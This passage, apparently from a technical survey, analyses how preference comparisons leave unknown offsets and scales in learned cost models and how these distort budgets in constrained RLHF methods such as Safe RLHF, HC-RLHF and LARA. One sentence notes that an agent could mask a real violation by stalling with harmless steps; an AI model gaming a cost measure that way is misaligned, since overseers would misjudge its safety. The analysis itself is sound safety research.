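Such noiseless comparisons never identify the scale. Theorem 3.11 shows that k-initial shaping and rescaling to c′ = a·c, for any positive a, both preserve the order of complete trajectories. The theorem gives only a minimum set of order-preserving changes, so there may be others.

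For fragments, the information lost depends on the environment, and Theorem 3.10 gives the limits. Multiplying all costs by a positive number never changes the order of the fragments. At the other extreme, some environments permit any change that keeps the steps in the same order and leaves a cost of 0 at 0. For example, if one harmful step is followed by harmless ones forever, any positive cost for the harmful step fits. In another environment, one action costs 1 and a second costs 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice in a row then costs as much as taking the second once. This tie fixes the ratio of the two costs, so only the scale remains free. In both environments, even noiseless comparisons of fragments preserve zero, because the empty fragment is one of those compared.

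Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that knowing how outcomes rank, but not how far apart their rewards are, can harm ordinary reward maximisation. For example, an agent might choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning r or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if r is 11, and −0.5 if r is 9. Noiseless annotators rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their labels cannot show whether the agent should gamble. Logistic annotators with β = 1 would wrongly prefer safety to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if r were 11 and about once in 8,100 if it were 9. This difference would reveal r in principle, but no project collects that many labels for one pair.

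Annotators who make no mistakes can also reveal distances between costs if they compare lotteries (probability distributions over trajectories). If an annotator finds a guaranteed trajectory of cost 4 exactly as bad as even odds of trajectories with costs 0 and 8, the first trajectory's cost must lie halfway between the other two. Doubling all three costs, or adding 5 to each, does not change that judgement. By Theorem 3.12, preferences over lotteries determine the cost function up to k-initial shaping and a positive scale factor.

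The theorems about noisy comparisons assume that β is known. If it is unknown, the scale is not identified, as with single responses. Comparisons of complete trajectories then determine the reward only up to k-initial shaping and scale, exactly as lotteries do, while comparisons of fragments fix the zero but not the scale. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies several experts of unknown reliability. If comparisons connect all the trajectories, they determine the rewards and reliabilities only up to a shift and a rescaling. Because some experts may systematically choose the wrong clip, the direction of the scale is also undetermined, since reversing the signs of all the rewards and reliabilities fits the data equally well. The paper resolves this by assuming that most experts are reliable.

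### Clips of equal length

Theorem 3.8 requires comparisons between fragments of different lengths, but in practice the two fragments in a pair usually have the same length. *PEBBLE* (2021), a widely used method for teaching simulated robots, shows people one-second clips and sums the rewards of the steps in each clip. Knox and colleagues also assume that both fragments in each pair have the same number of steps.

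Without discounting, adding a constant d to the cost of every step raises the total for an n-step segment by n·d. If two segments have equal length, both totals rise by the same amount and the choice probability does not change. An offset of 0.02 per step adds 1 to both totals in a comparison of 50-step clips, but it adds 20 over a 1,000-step episode. If the budget is 10 per episode, a policy whose true average cost is 5 would have a measured cost of 25 and appear to exceed the budget. With an offset of −0.02, a policy whose true average cost is 25 would have a measured cost of 5 and appear to stay within it.

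Comparing clips of different lengths would identify the constant. If a 50-step clip and a 30-step clip were equally harmful, an offset of 0.02 per step would make the longer one 0.4 worse, and the model would predict that 60% of annotators choose it as more harmful instead of 50%. This works only if people add up harm over time. If they judge a clip by its worst moment or its average, they would respond to length differently, and the estimated constant would be wrong. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of minimum and maximum lengths to future work.

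Knox and colleagues studied the same constant in rewards. If every episode has the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's total, so the ranking of policies does not change. If episodes can end early, it can reverse the ranking. In their grid-world example, each step earns −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Raising this to +1 leaves every comparison of equal-length segments unchanged, but the best policy now avoids the goal forever. In their experiments with tasks of this kind, the standard model performed "catastrophically poorly" unless they corrected for the problem. They suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers often force all episodes to run for a fixed time.

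When all episodes have the same length, a constant offset per step doesn't change which policy maximises reward, but it does affect a cost budget, because the 20 extra units still count towards it. If episode length varies, an agent could also make up for a real violation by stalling, since an offset of −0.02 per step lowers its measured cost by 1 for every 50 harmless steps it adds.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available ones. In their example, a car speeds towards a wall in one clip and escapes with a scrape in the other. The first clip ends before the crash does any damage, so it has the higher sum of rewards, but most people would probably prefer the second. In a delivery game with human participants, regret predicted people's choices better than summed rewards did and led to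 better policies. They also prove that comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies, even when episodes vary in length.

A model of regret would not determine the zero point from which a cost budget is measured. Regret depends only on how much worse each action is than the best one in the same state, and Skalse and colleagues show that potential shaping leaves those differences unchanged. Yet potential shaping can shift the total cost of every episode by a constant k.

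### Applying the test to a budget

Skalse and colleagues do not discuss budgets, but their test extends to them directly. Let J(π) be the average total cost of a policy π, and let the use be the set of policies that a budget b permits:

g(c) = {π : J(π) ≤ b}

Comparisons of complete trajectories cannot distinguish two cost functions whose totals over each trajectory differ by the same constant d. Because J′(π) = J(π) + d for every policy π, both functions rank policies in the same order and assign the lowest cost to the same policies. The comparisons are therefore sufficient for minimising cost.

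The permitted sets differ because, under the second function, a policy meets the budget if J(π) ≤ b − d. Suppose three policies have average costs of 3, 8 and 14. A budget of 10 permits the first two. Adding 5 to every total gives averages of 8, 13 and 19, so only the first is permitted. Subtracting 5 gives −2, 3 and 9, so all three are permitted.

This happens for any non-zero d, as long as some policies meet the budget and others exceed it. An agent can choose at random between two policies at the start of each episode, and by varying the odds it can get any average cost between theirs. Some policy therefore has an average cost just within the budget and another has one just over it, and the shift moves one of them across. So f(c) = f(c′) but g(c) ≠ g(c′), and the data fail the test.

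The last column of the table applies this argument to each kind of data. The other columns follow Skalse and colleagues' theorems.

| Data, in unlimited supply | What they leave open | Enough to find the cheapest policy? | Enough for a budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total cost of every complete trajectory | Shaping with k = 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of all fragments, β known | Nothing that matters | Yes | Yes |
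| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, β known | k-initial shaping | Yes | No |
| Preferences over lotteries | k-initial shaping, scale | Yes | No |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least k-initial shaping and scale | Not always | No |
| Noiseless comparisons of all fragments | At least scale | Not always | Not in general |

The first and third rows differ by a single number. If β is known, comparisons of complete trajectories determine the difference in total cost between any two trajectories, so learning the true total cost of one trajectory would be enough to apply the budget.

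### Learning from behaviour under a constraint

A developer can also use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from an expert's observed behaviour. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to a potential that depends on the state. This standard result resembles Theorem 3.9.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what remains identifiable if the expert was acting under a budget constraint. In one of their examples, an expert chooses repeatedly between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. The choices are random and follow a logistic model, so without a constraint the expert would choose the better action 88% of the time. A constraint caps this at 75%, and the expert chooses it exactly that often. An observer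 who ignores the constraint infers a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who knows about the constraint can infer only that the gap is at least ln 3, since a gap of 2 or 200 would produce the same behaviour.

They prove that, in general, when a constraint is active, the expert's behaviour is also consistent with rewards that place extra value on whatever the constraint limits. A learned reward can therefore fail under a different budget. Guaranteeing the right policy for all budgets and for small changes in the environment requires knowing the reward up to a single constant.

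That constant is harmless because it belongs to the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take the costs and the threshold as known, so their costs have no unknown offset. They define each policy's cost as a weighted average over steps, so adding a constant to every step's cost would tighten the limit by that constant.

All these results also assume that the observed person discounts the future exponentially, by the same factor at each step. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) cite evidence that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, which can make them reverse their plans as time passes. Skalse and Abate prove that such a person's behaviour generally doesn't determine the reward well enough to identify even the best policy.

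### Judging several objectives at once

Annotators sometimes weigh speed, helpfulness and safety in a single judgement. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) also lets them answer that two trajectories are incomparable because each is better in some respect. In its extension of Bradley-Terry, the answers identify differences in the sum of the objectives, but not the separate objectives. With two objectives, the data do not show which is which, and the size of the conflict between them depends on an unknown sensitivity. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the data.

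Suppose one trajectory beats another by 4 on one objective and ties on the other. A learner that assumes annotators are twice as sensitive to conflict between the objectives as they are would infer advantages of 3 and 1. The sum is still correct, so a policy that maximises it would be unaffected. However, enforcing a budget on harm requires the harm value itself, which is a reason to collect separate judgements of harm, as Dai and colleagues do.

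## How an unknown offset changes a cost budget

An unknown offset does no harm in ordinary reward training, but it can determine how strict a cost budget is. It does this through the rule that adjusts the Lagrange multiplier.

### Why the offset cancels in reward training

With the drift penalty included, the usual RLHF objective is:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − κ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and κ is the weight on that movement. The policy that maximises the objective is

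π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/κ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/κ) over all responses to the prompt. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(f(x)/κ) for every response to x, so the factor cancels. Suppose κ is 1 and the reference policy answers in full half the time and refuses half the time. If a full answer has a reward of 1 and a refusal has a reward of 0, the best policy answers in full with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%. With rewards of 101 and 100, the probability is the same.

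*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds a training method on this fact. It puts two reward functions in the same class if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and shows that every member of a class leads to the same best policy. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(x,y) = κ ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + κ ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

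The formula also treats each prompt separately. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) point out in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* that the best policy does not depend on the mix of prompts used in training.

The same holds if the reward is r − λc for a fixed λ. Adding f(x) to the cost lowers the combined score of every response to x by λf(x), which cancels in the same way. A developer who chooses λ by hand can ignore the offset, but has no control over the resulting average cost. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, gave worse results than adjusting λ during training.

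### The offset in the Lagrangian

Replacing c with c + k in the Lagrangian gives

L = E[r] − λ(E[c] + k − b) = E[r] − λ(E[c] − (b − k))

For any fixed λ, the term λk is constant, so it affects only the multiplier update and not the policy update. Training now raises λ when E[c] exceeds b − k, so the effective budget is b − k instead of b, as in the trajectory case.

Dai and colleagues' update rule shows the effect directly. With α as the step size, it is

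ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ(E[c] − b)

An offset of k adds αλk to the right-hand side of every update. A binary search for λ is also sensitive to the offset if each step compares a measured average cost with the budget.

Du and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses different data to update the policy and λ. For a given λ, it trains the policy directly on comparisons of harm, with a version of direct preference optimisation in which Z(x) again cancels. They prove that this procedure has the same best policies as training separate reward and cost models and then maximising r − λc. Updating λ requires the policy's average cost, so annotators label individual responses from the current policy as safe or unsafe. Because collecting these labels during training is expensive, in their experiments they either fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 or took the average cost from a model published by Dai and colleagues,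 which was trained on safety labels as well as comparisons.

Some papers set the budget to zero and treat this as harmless. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* does so "without loss of generality". This is valid if training can learn the offset, because a cost of c with a budget of b is the same constraint as a cost of c − b with a budget of 0. But comparisons do not determine how much to subtract, and the paper's method relies on safety labels for that.

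### The toy case with four offsets

In the toy case, the full answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of +2, the refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2, and the budget is 0. The table shows what happens when training produces the same cost model with different offsets. Here p is the probability of a full answer.

| Offset k | Learned cost of full answer | Learned cost of refusal | Measured average cost | Highest permitted p | Multiplier λ |
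|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| +1 | 3 | −1 | 4p − 1 | 0.25 | 1/4 |
| +3 | 5 | 1 | 4p + 1 | None | Grows without limit |
| −3 | −1 | −5 | 4p − 5 | 1 | Falls to 0 |

The gap between the two costs is 4 in every row, so all four cost models fit any set of comparisons equally well. But the budget allows full answers half the time under one model, a quarter of the time under another, and always under a third. With an offset of +3, even a policy that always refuses is over budget, so no policy is feasible.

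The update rule determines how fast the multiplier changes. Suppose λ starts at 1, α is 0.04 (the value Dai and colleagues used in their second and third rounds of training), and the policy always adopts the best response for the current λ. With an offset of +3, the policy refuses every time and still has a measured cost of 1. The multiplier reaches about 1.6 after 10 updates, 4.4 after 20 and 176 after 27. Growth accelerates because each change in ln λ is proportional to λ. Dai and colleagues also divide the policy update by 1 + λ, so after 27 updates reward has a weight of about 0.6% and the procedure does little except minimise cost.

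With an offset of −3, the always-refusing policy has a measured cost of −5. The multiplier λ drops below 1/4 after 15 updates, and the policy switches to answering in full every time. Its measured cost is now −1, still under budget, so λ keeps falling towards 0. The true average cost is 2, the highest possible in this example.

If the multiplier grows without bound or falls to zero, the developer can at least see that something is wrong, although a correctly measured budget that is too strict or too loose can also cause this. With a shift of +1, training ends with a measured average cost of exactly 0 and a multiplier of 1/4, just as it would without the shift, so neither value shows the developer that the policy gives half as many full answers.

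With a drift penalty, the offset also changes the multiplier λ. If κ is 1 and the reference policy answers in full half the time, the best policy for a given λ answers in full with probability p = σ(1 − 4λ). With no offset, the measured cost meets the budget at p = 0.5, where λ is 0.25. With an offset of +1, it meets the budget at p = 0.25, where λ is about 0.52. The best policy for a given λ is the same under both cost models. The offset changes the policy by moving λ from 0.25 to 0.52, and a developer would have no reason to think either value wrong.

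### Offsets that differ between prompts

Comparisons within prompts permit a separate offset f(x) for each prompt. If the budget applies to the average over all prompts, the measured cost is

E[c(x,y) + f(x)] = E[c(x,y)] + E[f(x)]

so the effective budget is b minus the average of f(x). Large errors on individual prompts may therefore cancel. Suppose half the prompts are about medicine, with an offset of +3, and half are about weapons, with an offset of −3. The offsets average zero, so the budget permits exactly the policies it would permit without them, and λ settles at the same value.

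A budget for each prompt has no such protection. It requires the average cost of the responses to x to be at most b, and the offset changes this limit to b − f(x). If every prompt has the toy case's two responses and a budget of 0, no policy can meet the budget on medical prompts, while every policy meets it on weapons prompts. Separate budgets for medicine and weapons would have the same problem, because each topic has its own average offset. The stricter rule that Dai and colleagues begin with, that no response may have a cost above zero, would have it too. This rule would forbid even refusals on medical prompts and allow full answers on weapons prompts.

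Averaging over prompts helps only while the mix of prompts stays the same. The next table varies the share of medical prompts and keeps the two topics, their offsets, the toy case's true costs and the budget of 0 fixed.

| Share of medical prompts | Average offset | Effective budget | Highest permitted share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.5 | 1.5 | 87.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 75% | +1.5 | −1.5 | 12.5% |

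With correct costs, the last column would be 50% in every row, because the responses on the two topics are equally harmful. With b fixed, adding medical prompts to the training set makes the budget stricter, and adding weapons prompts makes it looser.

Developers do change the mix of prompts between rounds of training. Dai and colleagues trained their policy in three rounds, and before each one they rebalanced ordinary requests, dangerous requests the model already handled safely, and dangerous requests it did not. From the second round, they added prompts researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. They also trained a new cost model each round and lowered the budget from 0 to −3 after the first. Their safety labels limited how far each prompt's offset could drift. With comparisons alone, the budget could have effectively tightened by much more or less than 3, or even loosened.

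### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

The offset matters most when a system turns a budget into a formal guarantee. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) observe that Safe RLHF tries to keep the average cost within the budget but gives no assurance that the finished policy does so. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), adds a final test and returns a policy only if that policy passes.

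The method first trains a reward model and a cost model, each on comparisons alone, and divides the available prompts into two sets. It uses one set to train a candidate policy and reserves the other for the test. During training, it replaces the usual constraint with a more pessimistic one:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

The threshold τ is the budget, called b above. K is a positive number that depends on the sample sizes and on δ, the failure probability the user will accept. Training checks the policy against the same data many times, so the policy is more likely to pass by chance. The team therefore makes K larger than a single statistical test would require.

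The candidate policy then answers the reserved prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. From m scores with mean C̄ and standard deviation s, the test calculates an upper confidence bound,

U = C̄ + t × s/√m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ. If U is at most τ, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe because the developer can keep the old model.

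Theorem 4.2 states that

P(E[C] − τ ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

for the policy that the method returns, where C is the learned cost. The proof is short. The method can return a policy that is over budget only if the true mean is above τ while U is at or below it, and an upper confidence bound falls below the true mean with a probability of at most δ. The theorem assumes that C̄ follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation with thousands of prompts. If the costs have known upper and lower limits, Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar guarantee without that assumption.

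As printed, the algorithm compares the bound with 0 instead of τ, and the proof assumes τ has already been subtracted from the average cost. This makes no difference when τ is 0. If τ is −12, the printed test would approve a policy with an average cost of −1, so the implementation has to subtract τ from each score for the theorem to apply.

Adding k to every cost raises C̄ by k and leaves s unchanged, so U also rises by k. A policy then passes only if its original bound is at most τ − k. Suppose τ is 0 and two policies have average costs of −2 and +2, which the test measures almost exactly. With no offset, only the policy at −2 passes. With an offset of +3, neither passes, and with an offset of −3, both do. The theorem is true in all three cases because it concerns the mean of whatever score the cost model produces. It does not establish that a score of zero separates harmful from harmless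 responses.

The test accounts for statistical uncertainty but not for the offset, which may be much larger. HC-RLHF used 4,000 prompts for the test and set δ to 0.1, which makes t about 1.28. If the costs had a standard deviation of 5, the margin added to the mean would be about 0.1. Using more prompts would shrink this margin but not the offset.

The guarantee also requires prompts in use to come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that this may not hold, because harmful prompts may become more common or users may rephrase them to avoid detection. With per-prompt offsets, a change in prompts could also move the measured average across τ even if the new prompts and responses were no more harmful than the old ones.

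### The trials and the threshold sweep

To check the theorem, the HC-RLHF team ran 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open language model. Each trial used 1,000 training examples resampled from a larger dataset, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. In every trial, the candidate passed the safety test and its average learned cost was within the threshold on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent successes would have only about a 4% chance of occurring, so the result is reasonable evidence that the rate was lower. However, the team used a learned cost model to identify failures, so if the model's zero were in the wrong place, all 30 results could be wrong together. Since every candidate passed, the trials show that the pessimistic constraint worked in training, but not how well the test rejects unsafe policies.

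In a second experiment, the team trained one Llama3.2-3B policy for each of five thresholds, using 72,000 training examples. The table shows whether each policy's average learned cost met its threshold on held-out data.

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

The team recognises that one trial per threshold gives little information about failure rates, but the experiment is more informative about offsets. A threshold of −9 on a cost c imposes the same constraint as a threshold of 0 on c + 9, and produces the same multiplier updates. The column for −9 therefore shows what would have happened at a threshold of 0 if the cost model had given every response a cost 9 higher. Safe RLHF would have failed its constraint, even though the shifted cost model would have fitted the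 comparisons equally well. HC-RLHF would have met the constraint by producing a policy with a much lower original cost than the one it produces at τ = 0.

Other results from HC-RLHF do not depend on the offset because they come from a judge other than the cost model. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged the HC-RLHF version of Llama3.2-3B to be less harmful than the Safe RLHF version in 46% of comparisons and more harmful in 29%, with the rest tied. Compared with the model before safety training, it was judged less harmful in 85% and more harmful in 7%. This is good evidence that the training reduced harm, but it does not show that the average response is harmless, because a response can be less harmful than another and still be dangerous.

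### Where HC-RLHF's zero comes from

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues add terms to the cost model's loss that use safety labels to make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. HC-RLHF removes these terms. Chittepu and colleagues write that the terms "artificially inflate" the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, and that they prefer the standard Bradley-Terry objective. This accounts for the terms' effect on the gaps between scores, but they do not discuss losing the boundary. They keep Safe RLHF's threshold of 0 and, in their plots, mark responses with costs above 0 as harmful. They also specify that the threshold τ should be zero or negative, although the sign of a threshold has no fixed meaning when only comparisons determine the costs.

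The HC-RLHF paper does not describe a step that centres the scores, in either the main text or the appendix. According to the appendix, HC-RLHF builds on Safe RLHF's published code and uses the same hyperparameters unless it states otherwise. One of these is the weight on the penalty for large squared outputs. Dai and colleagues set this weight to 0 in Safe RLHF's first round and 0.01 in the next two, but the HC-RLHF paper does not specify which value it used. A weight of 0.01 would tend to centre the training responses' scores around zero, while a weight of 0 would leave the offset to chance.

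In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, a later paper from the same laboratory, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also trained a cost model only on comparisons, and found that the reference policy's responses had an average cost of about 0. We would expect this if the squared penalty had centred the scores on similar responses, although it could also be a coincidence. The cost model rated 55% of the reference policy's responses as safe, but if zero is just near the middle of the scores, that figure would be close to half however harmful the responses were.

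Under such centring, a budget of 0 means "no more harmful on average than the training responses". This may happen to be close to the real boundary between harmless and harmful responses. Dai and colleagues' annotators judged 53% of the responses from Alpaca-7B, their starting model, to be harmful, so the middle of a similar set of responses would lie near that boundary. After three rounds of safety training, the figure was 2.45%. If a new cost model were centred on the final model's responses, the same budget of 0 would be far stricter.

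The Safe RLHF baseline in the 2026 paper uses a threshold of −10, based on the reference policy's average cost of about 0, so it in effect requires a reduction of 10 from that policy. An offset raises both policies' averages equally, so it doesn't affect the reduction. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) studies guarantees of improvement, which an offset also doesn't affect.

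## How scale and shape affect multipliers, penalties and averages

The unit of cost is as arbitrary as its zero, but an error in the unit has different effects. It does not affect a budget of zero, but it changes every other budget. It also changes the meaning of the multiplier λ and of several training settings that developers often copy between projects.

### Rescaling the costs

Suppose training produces the cost model s·c instead of c, where s is a positive number, as would happen if the annotators had been s times as consistent. The constraint E[s·c] ≤ b is then the same as

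E[c] ≤ b/s

If b is 0, b/s is also 0, so the same policies meet the constraint. Doubling the costs has the same effect as changing a budget of 1 to 0.5, which is stricter, or a budget of −3 to −1.5, which is looser.

With a budget of 0, the Lagrangian for the rescaled costs is

E[r] − λ′E[s·c] = E[r] − (sλ′)E[c]

If λ* is the best multiplier for the original costs, the best λ′ is therefore λ*/s. Because λ is an exchange rate between reward and cost, doubling every cost halves its best value, and doubling every reward doubles it.

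In the toy case, the full answer has reward 1 and cost +2, and the refusal has reward 0 and cost −2. The table shows the highest permitted probability p of a full answer at three scales.

| Costs | λ* at a budget of 0 | p, budget −1 | p, budget 0 | p, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| +2 and −2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| +4 and −4 | 1/8 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

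A budget of 0 permits full answers half the time at every scale. A budget of 1 permits them 75% of the time with the original costs, 62.5% with doubled costs, and 100% with halved costs.

This protection depends on the zero point being correct. If the learned cost is s·c + k, a budget of 0 requires E[c] ≤ −k/s, so the scale determines how much a given offset distorts the constraint. With an offset of +1, the policy can give full answers 25% of the time under the original costs and 37.5% of the time under the doubled costs.

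### Step sizes, caps and the drift penalty

Even with a budget of 0, the scale affects how λ reaches its final value. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* uses a common update rule,

λ_new = max(0, λ + α·E[c])

where α is the step size. Multiplying the costs by s makes each step s times as large and the target s times as small, so λ moves s² times as fast relative to its target. Suppose λ starts at 0 in the toy case and α is 0.04. The policy answers in full every time until λ passes 1/4, so λ rises by 0.08 per update and passes the target on the fourth. With doubled costs, it rises by 0.16 per update and passes its new target of 1/8 on the first. A step size that gives smooth training with one cost model can therefore make λ swing back and forth with another.

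Dai and colleagues' update rule for ln λ avoids this problem. The cost appears in the rule only in the product λ(E[c] − b), and if the budget is 0, that product stays the same when the costs double and λ halves. The effect of the starting value of λ still depends on the unit of cost. They start λ at 1, 0.5 and 1 in their three rounds, and starting at 1 with doubled costs is like starting at 2 with the original costs. The effect of the step size also depends on the unit of reward, because doubling the rewards doubles the target for λ and makes ln λ change twice as fast near it.

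Some developers cap λ to keep training stable. In the toy case, a cap of 0.2 would prevent λ from reaching 1/4, so the policy would answer in full every time and stay over budget. If the costs were doubled, the target would be 1/8, so the same cap would not affect the final policy.

The weight on the drift penalty, κ, is measured in reward per unit of KL divergence. The best policy for a given λ depends on (r − λc)/κ, so doubling both r and λ has the same effect as halving κ. In the toy case, with κ = 1, no cost term and a reference policy that answers in full half the time, doubling the rewards raises the share of full answers from 73% to 88%.

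Normally the unit of cost doesn't affect κ, because λ adjusts and λc stays the same. Dai and colleagues' implementation is an exception. They set the KL coefficient to 0.1, subtract half of the drift penalty from the reward, add the other half to the cost, and divide the combined objective by 1 + λ. Multiplying out shows that the policy in effect maximises

E[r] − λE[c] − 0.05(1 + λ) KL

The weight on drift therefore grows with λ, and is 0.25 at λ = 4. If the costs are doubled, a λ of 2 gives the same trade-off between reward and cost, but the weight on drift falls to 0.15, which lets the policy move further from its starting point.

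### Choosing the weight by hand

If a developer fixes λ in advance, an offset doesn't change the best policy, but a change of scale can. With λ = 0.2 in the toy case, the full answer scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the refusal scores 0.4, so the best policy always answers in full. Doubling the costs changes these scores to 0.2 and 0.8, so the best policy always refuses. A drift penalty makes the change more gradual. If κ = 1 and the reference policy answers in full half the time, doubling the costs reduces full answers from 55% to 35%.

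Dai and colleagues tested seven fixed weights, using GPT-4 as the judge, and found that 0.5 was too low and 5 too high. The useful range, around 1 to 2, is specific to their pair of reward and cost models. If the cost model's score gaps had been a tenth as wide, weights of 10 and 20 would have had the same effect as 1 and 2 did.

Adjusting λ did better than any of the seven fixed weights, but this is weaker evidence that λ has to change during training. In theory, fixing λ at the adaptive method's final value gives the same best policy if the drift penalty is the same. The seven weights may have missed that value. Alternatively, changing λ may help in practice because the policy never fully adapts to any one value, and lowering the weight once the policy meets its budget leaves more room to improve helpfulness. Training a policy with λ fixed at the final adaptive value would distinguish these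 explanations.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, use a chosen λ to relabel existing comparisons. They score each response as r_λ = r − λc, using reward and cost models that they already have, and generate new preferences with

P(y₁ is preferred to y₂) = σ(r_λ(x,y₁) − r_λ(x,y₂))

Direct preference optimisation then trains the policy on the new labels. The full algorithm alternates this step with the usual update of λ.

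In this method, the ratio between the units of reward and cost determines which response r_λ scores higher, and their overall size determines how random the new labels are. In the toy case with λ = 0.2, the two responses differ by 0.2 in combined score, so about 55% of the labels favour the full answer. Doubling both rewards and costs preserves the trade-off but raises that share to about 60%.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with a budget of 0. They sampled five responses to each of 2,000 prompts and scored them with learned reward and cost models.

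| Policy | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| Ordinary direct preference optimisation | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Constrained version, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| Constrained version, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |

A λ of 0.4 narrowly met the budget and kept more reward than a λ of 1. But 0.4 is about right only for these two models. If the costs were half as large, a λ of 0.4 would have the same effect as 0.2 does here, and the policy would probably exceed the budget. A developer would need a λ of about 0.8 to get the same result.

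### Calibrating the weight to a cost model

Chittepu and colleagues use Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA) to choose among a frozen model's responses. LARA finds λ for whatever reward and cost models it receives. The team generated 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. For any λ, they could estimate the best policy's average cost by weighting each response by e^((r − λc)/κ), and they used binary search to find the λ at which this average met the budget. As a precaution, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 resampled versions of the data and used the 97.5th percentile of the results. For a new prompt, LARA generates 20 responses and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

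They also prove a bound on the error in λ that shrinks with more prompts and more responses per prompt. The bound covers sampling error and treats the two scoring models as given. Recalibration corrects for a change in the cost model's scale if the budget is 0; otherwise, the developer has to rescale the budget too.

With cost models trained only on comparisons, they chose nonzero budgets of −4 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, explaining that the Llama model already had a low average cost. The calibrated λ was 0.6 for Llama. For Qwen it was 2.0, a value they used on Llama as an example of penalising cost too heavily.

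A sweep over budgets for Llama shows how much the unit can matter. The first three columns of the table give the sweep's results. The last column gives the change of scale, calculated with the formula b/s, that would make a budget of −4 equivalent to the budget in that row.

| Budget | Calibrated λ | Average cost | Scale at which −4 has this effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −3.50 | 2 |
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 | 1.33 |
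| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 | 1.14 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 | 1 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 | 0.94 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 | 0.89 |
| −5 | No policy meets the budget | – | 0.8 |

If the gaps between the cost model's scores were a third wider, a budget of −4 would have no effect, because choosing the response with the highest reward would already meet it. If the gaps were 20% narrower, no choice among the 20 responses would meet it. Somewhat more consistent annotators could widen the gaps that much, and somewhat less consistent annotators could narrow them that much.

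LARA searches for λ between 0 and a fixed maximum, which may be too low to meet the budget. In the table, a maximum of 10 would be enough for a budget of −4.25, but a budget of −4.5 requires λ = 17.4.

Changing λ had much less effect on the ratings of an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, whose 1-to-10 scores for the selected responses' helpfulness and harmlessness hardly varied. Chittepu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o-mini's two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned reward and cost models they used for evaluation, so it may have been judging overall quality. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much real harm a unit of learned cost represents.

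### Penalties that apply only above the budget

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep λ fixed but charge the policy only when it exceeds the budget:

maximise E[r] − λ max(E[c] − b, 0)

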